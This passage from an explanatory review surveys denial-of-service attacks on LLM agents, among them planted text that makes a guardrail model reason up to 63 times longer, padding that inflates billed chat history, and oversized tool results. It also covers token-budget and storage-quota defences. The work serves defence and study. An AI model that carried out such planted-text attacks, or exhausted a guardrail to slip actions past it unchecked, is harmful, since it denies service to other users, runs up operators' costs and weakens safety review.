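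Safety checks can be overloaded too. Many agents use a guardrail, often a second language model, to review each proposed action before carrying it out. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted text can make the guardrail reason at such length that it generates 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In complete agent systems, the peak delay grew 18-fold in a desktop agent and 148-fold in a multi-agent system. Six earlier methods for prolonging a model's output achieved at most a 1.2-fold increase, apparently because a guardrail inspects an unrelated puzzle instead of trying to solve it.

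Chat history can also be expensive without filling any memory, because it persists like long-lived data and the provider charges the operator for it each time the agent resends it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Persistent Billable State* by adding 400 tokens of padding to one tool result. Each of the next three model calls was about 400 tokens longer than in a normal session. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens.

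In the same study, the total input over a session was up to 14,293 times the size of the first call. This figure is not comparable with the factor of 658, because total input also grows in harmless sessions. If the first input and each later addition are the same size, ten calls give a ratio of 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55. Dollar amounts give a clearer comparison, as the most expensive attack session cost $3.40 and the most expensive harmless one cost $0.025. Of the 69 attack sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10.

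| Study | What guided the search | What the researchers only reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Number of tool calls and output length | Energy, graphics-processor memory, speed of other work |
| *From Shield to Target* | Length of the guardrail's reasoning | Delay, effect on other agents |
| *OTora* | Reasoning tokens, correct results, consistency | Delay |
| *ThinkTrap* | Output length | Delay, throughput, graphics-processor memory |
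| *Persistent Billable State* | Nothing, the attacks did not adapt to such readings | Tokens and cost |

All four searches relied on the amount of text or the number of calls. None used delay, although the researchers could measure it, which suggests that response time would be a poor first choice for guiding a fuzzer. Token counts are more exact, but they would not help a fuzzer find a flaw that uses too much disk space, because a request to download a file can produce the same short tool call whether the file is 1 KB or 1 GB. So none of these studies shows that an outsider could find the kind of flaw AgentDoS looks for.

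### Can one user's model calls affect everyone else?

As mentioned earlier, Luo and colleagues expect the model provider's isolation to protect an agent's other users.

That does not hold when an operator runs the model itself. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, an unrelated workload that shared an eight-GPU server with the attacked agent lost between 35% and 66% of its speed, depending on the model and benchmark, and about half on average. Li and colleagues sent ten prompts a minute to a small model on four consumer GPUs. After about 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the GPUs ran out of memory and many requests failed. A larger installation would last longer, but its users would still share the same GPUs. Sharing a guardrail creates a similar weakness, since agents have to wait while it finishes a long analysis for another agent.

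In most of these studies the attacker controls a tool or a web page, while in AgentDoS the attacker is an ordinary user. This affects how easily someone could cause the load, but not what happens to other users once the server is busy.

The claim is more plausible for large commercial providers, though none of the studies tried to overload one, so there is no direct evidence either way. But a provider that isolates its customers from each other doesn't necessarily isolate the users of one agent. The operator often pays for all of them through a single account, which may have a rate limit and a spending cap. A cap of $1,000 a month would cover 40,000 sessions at $0.025 each but only 294 at $3.40. Once the cap was reached, the agent would be unavailable to everyone, even though the provider's machines were still working normally. Operators therefore need limits for each user as well as for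 the whole account.

### A budget for tokens

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that limits token use within each task. A trusted program divides the task into fixed subtasks and grants each one a token budget only once, based on how many tokens harmless tasks needed. The program also checks the result of each subtask itself, so a false report of progress from a tool cannot release more tokens.

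Every model call goes through a gateway that reserves tokens before spending them. Suppose a subtask has 10,000 tokens:

1. The first call has an input of 3,000 tokens and may produce an answer of up to 2,000, so the gateway reserves 5,000.
2. The call actually uses 3,500. The gateway returns the other 1,500, which leaves 6,500.
3. A tool then returns a huge text, and the next input grows to 5,000 tokens. With the maximum answer, the call could need 7,000, so the gateway refuses it.

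The program can then try to rescue the subtask with tokens from a separate recovery pool, which all subtasks share. Restarting or renaming the subtask does not refill the pool or the original budget. Depending on the attack, 21% to 31% of attacked tasks succeeded without this recovery step, compared with 55% to 64% with it.

Chen and colleagues tested three attacks at several strengths. The table gives the average tokens per task at the highest strength, with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. Without an attack or a budget, a task used 179,400 tokens.

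| Attack | No budget | With budget | Reduction | Share of the extra tokens removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 96% |
| Padding that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 65% |
| Repeated error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 29% |

The reduction in the last row is small partly because the attack was weak, adding only 22% to the normal cost. On harmless tasks, 76% succeeded with or without the budget, at nearly the same cost. Under the heaviest padding attack, however, 43% succeeded with the budget and 57% without it, so the budget evidently stopped some tasks that would otherwise have finished.

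Other studies found similar trade-offs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, token caps limited the damage, but the attack usually still worked and used up most of what the cap allowed. A guardrail that reaches its limit must either let an unchecked action through or block it, and blocking denies service to the legitimate user. Shortening the history is less disruptive if the agent keeps the important facts. On tasks that depended on earlier results, Zhang and colleagues found that agents with a compressed history succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. When the researchers deleted old results instead, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases with each provider.

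Chen and colleagues cite AgentDoS as related work, but a token budget would not fix most of the flaws AgentDoS found. A tool that saves a 300 MB file and returns "saved" uses few tokens. Their gateway also limits the number and duration of tool calls and the size of the results, but these limits apply to a single run, so files from earlier runs would stay on the disk.

The same accounting could work for storage. The application would reserve space from the user's quota before a download, then adjust the reservation to the file's actual size afterwards. It would release the space only when it deleted the file. The quota would have to apply per user, because a user could get around a per-session quota by starting a new session.

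### Whom the source-code requirement protects

Luo and colleagues argue that the need for source code limits the misuse of AgentDoS against closed commercial services. This is reasonable for a service whose code is entirely private, because an attacker would not have the list of sinks or the resource readings and would have to experiment on a live system, where the vendor might notice.

The 16 agents in which AgentDoS found flaws are all open source, so an attacker can install the same version privately, test it, and use the results against a public installation that still runs it. A commercial service built on one of these projects may inherit the flaw even if the company keeps its own additions secret. Defenders have the same access to the code and can run the test before an attacker does.

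The researchers' public package contains the set of 20 agents and the implementations used for comparison, but not the AgentDoS prototype, which other researchers have to apply for. The package is only 126.5 kB, far too small to hold a million lines of code, so it presumably identifies the agents without including their full source. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments will need to obtain the same versions of the agents.

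Restricting the prototype probably delays unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The paper includes the scoring formulas, the list of sinks and most of the instructions to the language model. The prototype has about 6,900 lines of code, and a capable programmer with a coding model could probably build something similar. Attackers can find some of the flaws without a fuzzer, just by reading a few functions.

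The restriction also hinders defenders. Luo and colleagues say developers would benefit from the tool, but they offer access to researchers who provide evidence of their qualifications. A volunteer who maintains a small agent project may not qualify. Letting verified maintainers use the tool on their own projects would help the people who can fix the flaws, and it would add little risk because they already have the code.
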